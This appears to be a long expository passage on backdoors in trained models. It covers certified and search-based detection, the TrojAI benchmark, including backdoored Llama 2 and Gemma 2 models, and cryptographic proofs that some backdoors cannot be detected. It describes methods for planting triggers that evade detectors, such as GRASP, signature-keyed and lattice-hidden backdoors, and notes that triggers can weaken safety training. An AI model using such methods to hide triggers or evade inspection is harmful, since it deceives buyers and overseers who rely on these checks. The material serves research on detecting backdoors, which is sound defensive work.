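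Suppose there are four classes and the noise is mild. In a clean model, most noisy copies keep the original image's class, so each class gets a share of about 1/4. A backdoored model assigns the triggered version of every image to the target class, and usually nearby images too. If the trigger is small, the original image is close to its triggered version, and some of its noisy copies fall in the region assigned to the target class. If 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes fall there, the target class gets an average share of (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 55%.

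To decide how high a score is suspicious, the tester trains clean reference models on the small set of clean images and scores each one the same way. This is a form of conformal calibration, which ranks a new value among values from known cases. With 100 reference models and a 5% significance level, CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than at least 95 of them.

The guarantee follows from a fact about normally distributed noise. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the sampled images, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Let π be the trigger's robustness, the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model still assigns to the target class. Moving the centre of the noise back from the triggered image to the ordinary one can't reduce this share below

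Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If this is above the alarm threshold s* from the reference models, the suspect model's score must be above it too. Rearranged, CBD is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*))

For σ = 1 and s* = 0.5, the guarantee covers a trigger with π = 0.9 if it changes images by less than 1.28. For π = 0.7, the limit is 0.52.

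Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 backdoored models for each of four image collections. The triggers were random patterns of size 0.75 or less, and each worked at least 90% of the time. With the most favourable settings, the results were:

| Images | Detected | Certified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
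| TinyImageNet (photographs, more classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The certified share is the share of attacks that met the condition. The researchers could calculate it because they had made the triggers and knew Δ and π. A buyer knows neither, so if the model passes, the buyer can conclude only that the model has no trigger that satisfies the condition for the sampled images. How many real attacks would satisfy the condition depends on what attackers do.

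The certified shares in the table also rely on discarding the 20 highest-scoring reference models in every 100 as outliers. The suspect model then needs to outscore only 76 of the 100 to be flagged, which raises the theoretical ceiling on the false-alarm rate, with many reference models, from 5% to 24%. The ceiling depends on the assumption that reference models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models. They did in all four collections, probably because they had less training data.

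The condition excludes many ordinary stickers. Changing a 3-by-3 patch of a colour image from black to white moves the image by √27, or about 5.2, which is seven times the limit in the main experiment. With square patches like those of Gu and colleagues, CBD detected 75% to 95% of the backdoored models, but the guarantee covered 15% of them for traffic signs, 65% for house numbers and 25% for small photographs. With a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, the guarantee covered 85% to 100% of the backdoored models.

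### Searching a family without a proof

A tester who gives up the guarantee can search much larger families of triggers on much larger models. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box method for a developer who has received one model and a few clean images. The developer chooses templates, such as patches, blended patterns or warping effects, and the method searches for the most successful trigger that fits each template.

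The search needs class probabilities as well as final answers, because a small improvement in a trigger rarely changes any answer. For each image, DeBackdoor takes the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and converts the difference δ into a score between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here λ sets how sharply the score jumps from 0 to 1. The average over the images closely follows the success rate but rises smoothly as the trigger improves. DeBackdoor then uses simulated annealing, changing the trigger in small random steps. It keeps every improvement, and early in the search it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

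In DeBackdoor's experiments, 32 images and 10,000 search steps were enough, or at least 320,000 queries per target class. The search took about a minute per class on one graphics processor. For most types of trigger, the final scores separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly or almost perfectly. In one of the harder cases, where a colour filter changed a single class of traffic sign, DeBackdoor found 74% of the backdoors with 4% false alarms.

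Simulated annealing finds the best trigger in the family if it runs for long enough, but there is no proof that 10,000 steps are enough for a given model. If the search finds no working trigger, the developer therefore can't state a probability that the family contains none. As with any detector, the evidence comes from the method's record on other models, and the results would look the same if the search had missed a working trigger.

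The number of clean images available is probably not the main constraint on such searches. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) measured how many a white-box tester needs for trigger inversion, a search for an input change that makes a suspect model misbehave as a backdoored one would. For each pair of classes, they looked for a small change that moves most images of one class into the other, and they flagged the model if one pair needed an unusually small change. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers with a four-pixel backdoor trigger, using 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 clean images per class. Detection accuracy rose with the number of images; it was above 80% with 10 per class and levelled off at a high value beyond 25 per class. The training set had 5,000 clean images per class, and the attacker had used 1,000 poisoned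 ones. In their main experiment, with 100 images per class, the same detector caught 23 of the 25 models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 74% to 99%.

### Triggers outside the family

A network that has passed Pham and Sun's test for 3-by-3 patches could still contain a backdoor that always responds to a 4-by-4-pixel white square. A 3-by-3 patch sets only nine of those 16 pixels, so the other seven would already have to be white in the image for the patch to trigger the backdoor. An attacker who knows which sizes buyers check can use a slightly larger trigger.

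Fixing the position also excludes most physical triggers. A yellow Post-it on a real stop sign covers different pixels in each photograph and varies in size and angle, so it is outside Pham and Sun's family, however small it is. The tests can also miss a trigger that affects only one class. If it works every time on one of ten equally common classes and never on the others, its overall success rate is 10%, far below θ. Pham and Sun suggest drawing images only from the affected class. With ten classes, a tester who doesn't know which one is affected would need 90 tests instead of ten, because each pair of original class and target needs its own test.

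For triggers of unknown shape, they suggest certifying a square large enough to cover the real trigger. They say the certificate then remains valid, but this doesn't always follow, because a larger square overwrites pixels that the real trigger leaves alone. The two are equivalent only where those pixels look the same in every image, as in the black margin around a digit. Another problem is that a large patch can draw a new digit over the old one. Popovic and colleagues found that, for this reason, patches of 10 by 10 pixels reached success rates near 100% even on clean digit classifiers, so no accurate classifier could pass a check that covers all patches of that size.

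Some triggers change each image differently. CBD neither detects nor certifies WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. Xiang and colleagues point out that such triggers are fragile, because adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote quickly reduces their success rate, but this is a defence applied while the model is in use. DeBackdoor detected WaNet perfectly in tests on three image collections, but only after its designers wrote the warping formula into a template and took the range of grid sizes from the original attack paper.

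Popovic and colleagues accept that limitation. They compare their method to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until somebody adds a description of it. They also argue that every tester has to define an attack somehow, whether through examples (of backdoored models or triggered inputs) or through a general description. On this view, naming a family of triggers only makes explicit a restriction that other methods also have. A detector trained on examples has limits that nobody has written down, but a buyer who knows that a certificate covers fixed 3-by-3 patches can see that stickers remain a risk and look for other protection.

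This is a good reason to state the limits, but it doesn't enlarge the certified families. A search can sometimes detect a backdoor whose trigger doesn't fit the search's template. LIRA is an attack that generates different noise for each image, but models trained with it also learned to respond to fixed noise patterns, which DeBackdoor found. On CIFAR-10, these patterns worked 75% of the time on average, compared with 16% for those it found on clean models. That gap is wide enough to detect the attack, but a certificate with θ = 0.9 would not rule out a pattern that works 75% of the time.

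## Judging detectors on models with planted defects

Some detectors, such as DeBackdoor, search for backdoors but can't prove that a model has none. Their results are only as credible as their record on benchmarks of models with planted defects. Researchers can build such a record for any detector and any size of model, but it supports a conclusion about a new model only if real backdoors are about as hard to find as those planted for the benchmark.

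### Error seeding in software

Software engineers tried the same idea in the 1970s. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program at random and then testing it as usual. If the testers find 80% of the added errors, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

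Suppose an engineer seeds S errors, and the testers find s of these and n real errors. The estimated number of real errors in the program is

N = n × S / s

If testers find 80 of 100 seeded errors and 40 real errors, the estimate is 50 real errors in total, 10 of which are still in the program.

Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for this estimate. The limits are wide when the counts are small. Suppose an engineer seeds 20 errors and the testers find 20 errors in all, 16 seeded and 4 real. The estimate is then five real errors, so one remains unfound. If the program had ten real errors, a random sample of 20 errors would include 16 or more seeded ones only 3.9% of the time, so the engineer can exclude ten with 95% confidence. But the result is still compatible with nine real errors, which would leave five unfound.

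All of this assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. If the testers in the first example found 80% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the program had 100 real errors and 60 are left instead of 10. The assumption is least plausible late in testing, when the testers have removed the easy errors and an engineer would struggle to invent new ones as obscure as those that remain.

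The assumption is harder to defend for backdoors because attackers try to hide them, whereas programmers don't try to hide their mistakes. Mills also planted errors in the program he wanted to assess, whereas a planted-defect benchmark consists of other models. A buyer with white-box access could reduce this second problem by planting backdoors in copies of the suspect model and checking whether the detector finds them. The copies would match the suspect model's architecture and task, but the planted backdoors would not match the attacker's skill.

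A poor result on a benchmark is easier to interpret than a good one. A detector that misses backdoors planted by standard methods will probably also miss those planted by an attacker who has studied it.

### From a detection rate to a probability

A buyer wants to know how probable it is that one particular model has a backdoor. Bayes' rule gives this from three numbers: the prior probability π that the model has a backdoor, the detector's detection rate d, and its false-alarm rate f. If the model passes, the probability is

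π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

With a prior of 1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this is 0.001/0.892, or about 0.11%. The same detector gives very different answers for other priors:

| Prior | After a pass | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |

In every row, a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by nine and an alarm multiplies them by nine. The benchmark can provide only this factor, not the prior odds.

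Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, and developers often train them so that the score is the probability of a backdoor. If half of the training models had a backdoor, the score assumes a prior of 50%. To correct it for a different prior π, the buyer converts the score to odds and multiplies them by π/(1 − π). With a prior of 1%, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 8.3%, and a score of 0.99 becomes 50%.

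A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors of two such detectors are independent, passing both divides the odds of a backdoor by 81. Passing the second adds almost no evidence if it misses every backdoor that the first misses.

### How large a benchmark has to be

The detection rate is an estimate from a limited number of models. If a detector finds 60 of 60 planted backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. If it finds 54 of 60, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 18.8%.

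The number of models in the benchmark therefore limits how much a pass can reassure a buyer, even if the detector makes no mistakes on them. The last column of this table gives the largest factor by which a pass can reduce the odds of a backdoor, using the upper limit on the miss rate and assuming no false alarms.

| Backdoored models, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate | Largest reduction in the odds |
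|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 2.5 times |
| 60 | 4.9% | 21 times |
| 144 | 2.1% | 49 times |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 times |

Each additional model requires a training run, so the size of the benchmark is part of the test budget. Adding models is practical for small image classifiers but much less so for large language models. The calculation also depends on the benchmark being a random sample of the backdoors that matter. If a benchmark has 60 backdoored models but only three kinds of trigger, its results are much weaker evidence about a fourth kind.

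### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI is a large exercise of this kind. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included recognising images, classifying text, detecting malware and steering simulated agents.

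The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and usually three sets of models. NIST published the training set and kept the test set on its own machines. It also kept a holdout set to check whether the research teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran on a virtual machine without network access. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours. Team members could not look at the test models, so they could not spot a trigger by eye and present the answer as the detector's.

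The evaluators reduced the training sets over time because real buyers rarely have hundreds of labelled models. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models. A March 2021 round on text sentiment had 1,656, and the first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12.

At first, the evaluators ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability p that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln p when there is one and −ln(1 − p) when there isn't. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 if the detector answers 90% and 13.8 if it answers 99.9999%. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their scores instead of improving detection.

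The programme later switched to the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on what share of the models have a backdoor, which makes rounds easier to compare. But a buyer can't put it into Bayes' rule, which requires choosing a threshold for raising an alarm and knowing the two error rates at that threshold.

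Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.92, and the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold with 10% false alarms, it detects 76% of the backdoors. If the prior probability of a backdoor is 1%, a model that passes has a 0.27% probability of containing one. If the buyer can tolerate only 1% false alarms, the same detector detects 37% of the backdoors.

One round on object detection, where a model has to locate and name several objects in a picture, also limited detectors to ten minutes per model. Existing detectors took 50 hours on average because they had to consider every combination of object, location and target class. ODSCAN, which one of the teams developed for this task, tries all the locations for a few steps, then continues only with the most promising ones. It took a few hundred seconds per model and reached an AUC of 0.95.

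### Detecting backdoors from the weights

The teams relied mainly on two methods. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's weights without running the model. A typical detector calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest values, along with measures of the layer's structure as a matrix. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored.

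A backdoor can leave a trace in the weights of a network's last layer. If every image with the trigger has to end up in the target class, whatever else it shows, then a much wider range of internal signals must lead to that class than to the others. In many networks, this gives the target class unusually large positive weights in the last layer. One team added up these weights for each class and used a standard outlier test to look for a class that stood out.

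Another approach treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for a weighted sum of them that separates clean from backdoored models. This works best if all the models started from the same published model, because the detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed. In the object-detection round with the ten-minute limit, subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

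Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because a network's internal neurons can change places without affecting how it works. The thousandth weight in one model may therefore not correspond to the thousandth weight in another. Sorting each layer's weights by size removes this problem but discards information about their position.

Reese and colleagues describe a test of sorting on data from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition. The challenge had four image-classification tasks, each with one architecture and 250 training models, half of them with a backdoor. All the models started from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. In a TrojAI round whose models came from pre-trained networks, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture. A buyer who doesn't know how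 the supplier trained a model may therefore not know whether to use the detector with or without sorting.

Weight analysis also tends to get worse as models grow. A large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes that each look like ordinary variation. When one team kept the dataset and the type of trigger the same, detection accuracy fell as model size increased. Other factors may have contributed to the drop, since the models also differed in architecture, and larger models provide more statistics, which require more examples to train the detector.

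### Detecting backdoors by reconstructing the trigger

The second method was trigger inversion. For image classifiers, the detector usually looks for the smallest patch that moves a set of clean images into a possible target class t. With the mask m and pattern δ from the definition of a trigger, it minimises

average loss of f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ) against t + λ × (size of m)

The first term is small if the model f assigns the altered images to class t, and λ sets how heavily the total penalizes large patches. The detector uses the gradient to adjust each pixel so that the total falls. It repeats this for every class and flags the model if the patch for one class is unusually small.

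Optimising a patch for every class is slow. K-Arm, a method from one of the teams, works on one class at a time and usually chooses the class whose patch is small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks another class, in case the patch for the real target class shrinks slowly at first. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

Words are harder to optimise than pixels because no word lies halfway between two others. PICCOLO solves this by replacing the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, which the search can change gradually. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds, PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9.

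As with the certified families, a detector's search has to cover the right kind of trigger. Some backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures need both a patch in the picture and a word in the question. Detectors that searched for only one of these had an AUC of about 0.6, and a detector that searched for both together reached 0.92.

The table below compares the two methods in seven rounds. It gives one team's results for weight analysis and the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

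| Task and date of round | Test models | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, Dec 2020 | 288 | – | 0.92 |
| Sentiment in text, March 2021 | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, Feb 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, Nov 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, Feb 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
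| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Some entries in the last column are not strictly trigger inversion. The detector for simulated agents, for example, measures how strongly an agent's decisions react to small changes in its observations. A backdoored agent may show no aversion to walking into lava.

Detection rates differ a lot between tasks and between detectors of the same general type. On PDF malware classifiers, weight analysis had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.99, depending on the team and the statistics it used. Even where a method carried over to a new domain in principle, the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. A buyer therefore needs results for the exact detector on the same kind of model, because an average over all of TrojAI would hide these differences.

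### Detectors tuned to one benchmark

Even within a single task, a detector may only have learned to recognize how one set of benchmark makers builds its models. To test this, the evaluators took three rounds of image classification, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran the detectors from each round on the models from the other two.

Several detectors did well only on models from the round they were submitted for. One team's December detectors performed well on the December models but poorly on the earlier and later ones. Some of another team's December detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February models, which nobody outside the evaluation team had seen when the teams built these detectors. The second team's February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. The evaluators count this as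 progress, but it is weaker evidence about new models than it looks, because the team had by then worked with models from all three rounds.

The evaluators also looked for overfitting within the February round, where a detector memorizes its training models. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models but badly on the test models. Its fifth did worse on the training models and better on the test models. In the three teams' results that the evaluators examined, scores were not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had probably not leaked much about the test models. This supports using the scores to estimate performance on more models from the same round, but not on a buyer's model, which comes from a different source.

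Combining detectors improved the results. For the December round, the evaluators trained a classifier on the scores of 17 detectors from three teams. Its cross-entropy was 0.148, and a version that used only five detectors reached 0.149. Combinations restricted to a single team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average, so the teams' detectors must have made partly different mistakes. However, the evaluators fitted and tested the combination on models from the same round, so it might not work as well on other models.

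### Clean models that look suspicious

The evaluators compared every team's best submission in each of the first 12 rounds. They found that 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%, were misclassified by at least half of the teams. The share ranged from 1% to 14% between rounds.

The evaluators suspected that these models had natural faults that resembled backdoors. To find out what the models had in common, the evaluators compared them with thousands of random groups of clean models from the same round. In the February 2021 image round, the suspicious models had more often received the strongest adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on manipulated inputs to make it more robust. In a later round on text sentiment, half of the 36 suspicious models came from just one of 11 datasets. These patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same properties caused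 no problems. The evaluators did not show that the suspicious models contained natural faults, and the detectors may instead have struggled with unfamiliar training data.

A detector's false-alarm rate can depend on how the developer trained the model. Suppose it is 10% on average but 30% for models with strong adversarial training. With a prior of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, an alarm on an adversarially trained model raises the probability of a backdoor to only 2.9%, compared with the 8.3% implied by the average false-alarm rate. A second detector also adds less evidence if it often raises false alarms on the same models as the first.

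In a separate experiment, the evaluators optimised small patches against traffic-sign classifiers to see how closely natural faults resemble planted triggers. Patches unrelated to a planted trigger never worked more than 80% of the time. In backdoored models, the optimisation often found the backdoor by accident. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class of sign the attacker had targeted, 73% caused the same misclassification as the planted trigger, and most of these also looked similar to it.

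This is encouraging for trigger inversion, but the gap came partly from the benchmark, because the evaluators had trained the models to resist such patches. Reese and colleagues also list 28,235 models that the evaluators trained but did not use in the rounds, some because they failed the accuracy criteria. Real attackers and developers don't select their models this way.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

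An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works one time in five and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. BackdoorLLM, an early benchmark for backdoors in language models, showed that even a trigger that rarely works by itself can make it considerably easier to get a model to ignore its safety training.

A backdoor that works only some of the time is harder to distinguish from a natural fault. In object detection, ODSCAN often reconstructed only an approximate version of the planted trigger, which worked 50% to 70% of the time. Optimised patches on clean models also worked more than 50% of the time, so ODSCAN needed a second signal, the model's confidence in the objects it reported. If the planted trigger worked only 60% of the time, its reconstruction would probably work even less often and could easily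 look like a natural fault.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat a particular detector. One TrojAI team concluded that searches that follow the gradient find planted triggers so easily because of how the model's output changes near inputs with the trigger. The team then built GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that alters this behaviour during training. The resulting backdoors still worked but escaped detection by gradient-based trigger inversion. A benchmark without such attacks overestimates how well these detectors would do against an attacker who knows about them.

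### Perfect scores on language models

Two teams reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round on large language models. The evaluators had planted backdoors in versions of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both the trigger and the answer it produced were random sentences of 5 to 20 words.

There are far too many possible triggers of this length to search, so BAIT, one of the two successful detectors, looks for the planted answer instead. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence after the trigger has also learned that each word of that sentence follows the one before. For every token in the vocabulary, BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, adds that token as the start of an answer, and observes how the model continues. With most tokens the continuation depends on the prompt, but with the first token of the planted sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence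 after many different prompts, even without the trigger. The second detector also exploited memorisation, by looking for sequences whose beginning made the rest unusually predictable.

The test set for this round contained only 12 models. If six of them had a backdoor, a detector that guessed would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But as the earlier table shows, a detector that finds all six backdoors could still have a miss rate of 39%. BAIT's developers also tested it on a larger set of 125 language models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. Its average AUC on that set was 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods they had adapted for comparison.

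Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They argue that there are too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be feasible, and that newer attacks use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. They also note that very few researchers have studied natural faults in language models, so there is little basis for estimating false alarms.

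The perfect scores are compatible with this conclusion because the April 2024 round tested only backdoors with a fixed answer. In another experiment, the evaluators planted a backdoor in Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model answer condescendingly whenever a prompt contained a certain ordinary word. The wording could be different every time, so BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find.

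## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Every detector described so far looks for a trace that a backdoor leaves, such as an unusually small patch, odd statistics in the weights or a sentence that the model completes too readily. An attacker who knows the detector can try to remove that trace, as GRASP does, and detector builders can then look for another. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves no usable trace. In their view, no inspection of a finished model can certify it against an attacker who had full control over its training.

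### What undetectable means

The proofs compare two trainers. The honest one follows a stated training method, and the dishonest one follows a modified version that also produces a secret key. A tester receives one model, chosen by a coin toss, and has to say which trainer it came from. The tester's advantage is

P(alarm | tampered model) − P(alarm | honest model)

or simply the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A tester with an advantage of a is right (1 + a)/2 of the time, so an advantage of zero is no better than guessing.

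A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues define computational undetectability separately for black-box and white-box testers. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if every test has an advantage close to zero, including those with unlimited computing time. The largest advantage any test can achieve is the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and tampered models.

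Measuring accuracy on a clean test set is an efficient test, so models with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as honest ones. The same reasoning applies to robustness certificates. Suppose an efficient procedure certifies a model only if no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. It must then reject every model with a backdoor that small changes can trigger. If those backdoors are undetectable, it must also reject nearly every honest model from the same training method, because otherwise its results would distinguish the two. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would be true even of an ideal training method whose honest models had no adversarial examples.

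### Digital signatures against black-box testers

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone without the secret key cannot efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is enough to backdoor any classifier. The tampered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original classifier's answer otherwise. In their example, a bank buys a model that decides on loan applications. The dishonest supplier sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

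The tampered and original models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input, whether through random or carefully chosen queries, has forged a signature. Designers of modern signature schemes typically aim for a forgery to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or around 10²² years at a billion steps per second. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

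Even after recording a hundred of the attacker's triggered applications, a bank can't produce another one, because that would also require forging a digital signature. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

A white-box tester has an advantage, because the signature check is somewhere in the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to find by inspection. Finding it would reveal the tampering but not a working trigger, since the public key in the weights can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

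A buyer who cannot find a backdoor may also be unable to remove it by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but further training by gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A buyer would presumably notice that training had no effect, which is suspicious in itself.

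### Backdoors hidden in random weights

To defeat white-box testers, an attacker needs weights that look right even when somebody reads them. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a method called random Fourier features, which trains only part of the network. The model classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the input values weighted by those numbers, and bᵢ is a random shift. The trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ once and then learns only the output weights wᵢ.

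In the tampered model, the gᵢ and bᵢ have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. The key has few non-zero entries, so the input changes only slightly.

To a tester without the key, the numbers look random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is to decide whether a set of normally distributed vectors is paired with unrelated random numbers or with numbers that follow a noisy repeating pattern along an unknown direction. Earlier work has shown that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies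 on this lattice problem being hard. Nobody has proved that it is, so the theorem is conditional, but a detector that reliably found these backdoors would also be a breakthrough in codebreaking.

The backdoor stays undetectable even if the dishonest trainer reveals the random numbers afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. That proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variance along an unknown direction that involves only a few variables, is computationally hard.

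These white-box backdoors lack the protection against copying that signatures give. The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether these backdoors survive further training.

### When unlimited computation hardly helps

A tester with unlimited computing time could break both kinds of backdoor, since no cryptographic assumption would hold. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove even this possibility for a class of deep networks. Their theorem, published in July 2026, has three conditions:

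- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a table of random, normally distributed numbers and outputs only m values, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

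With this backdoor, a comparatively large change to the input has almost no effect on the output, unlike the misread stop sign, where a small change has a large effect. The key z is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and for any input x the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. An attacker could use this against a system that treats two images as a match when the model's outputs for them are close. Adding z changes each pixel of a photograph by only one unit, which is hardly visible, so Bogdanov and colleagues add a larger multiple of z in their demonstration.

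Such near-collisions also exist in honest models. The first layer maps all 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s into m dimensions, so some of them must land very close to zero. If m is much smaller than n, a great many do, but finding one is as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the first layer and the key together.

This choice makes some first layers slightly too common. Let N(A) be the number of keys that would work for a first layer A. A layer with twice as many possible keys is twice as likely to come from the dishonest trainer, relative to the honest one. If N(A) were the same for every layer, the two trainers would produce identical distributions, and no test could tell them apart. The main part of the proof shows that N(A) varies very little:

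E[N²] / E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n) log(n/m) + e^(−cm))

where E is the average over honest layers, c is a positive constant and O(…) hides constant factors. From this, Bogdanov and colleagues derive a total variation distance of about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This part needs no cryptographic assumption. Hardness matters only for the claim that nobody else can find a comparable collision.

The distance between the distributions of honest and tampered layers is small but not zero, and a very simple test picks up most of it. The tester adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. For an honest layer, the total averages mn with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Fixing the layer's response to one direction lowers the average by almost m. For a first layer that reduces a 224 by 224 colour image (n = 150,528 values) to m = 3,000 values, that is only a tenth of a standard deviation,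 so a tester who uses the best threshold is right about 52% of the time. Testing more models together gives stronger evidence. With about 1,100 models, either all honest or all tampered with independently, the same test would have a 5% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of misses.

Checking whether a trigger exists cannot distinguish a tampered model from an honestly trained one, because both have triggers. The difference is that the dishonest trainer knows one, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

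### How much power the key gives

An undetectable backdoor is only worth having if its owner can do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor's strength:

strength = smallest output difference an outsider can find / largest output difference with the key

The outsider has full access to the model but limited computing time. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. The theorem guarantees a strength of roughly 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. In the example with 150,528 pixel values, this is about 6 × 10¹⁰ divided by β, ignoring constants.

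Bogdanov and colleagues criticise Goldwasser and colleagues for not analysing whether somebody without the key to their 2022 construction could find equally good adversarial examples. In the random Fourier features version, somebody without the key can find them with smaller changes to the input than the key requires, so that version's strength is below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

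The criticism weakens the case that a dishonest trainer gains anything from that construction, but it does not affect the undetectability theorem and gives a buyer little reassurance. Any efficient attack that works on the tampered models must work about as often on the honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. If such an attack exists, anyone could use it on either kind of model.

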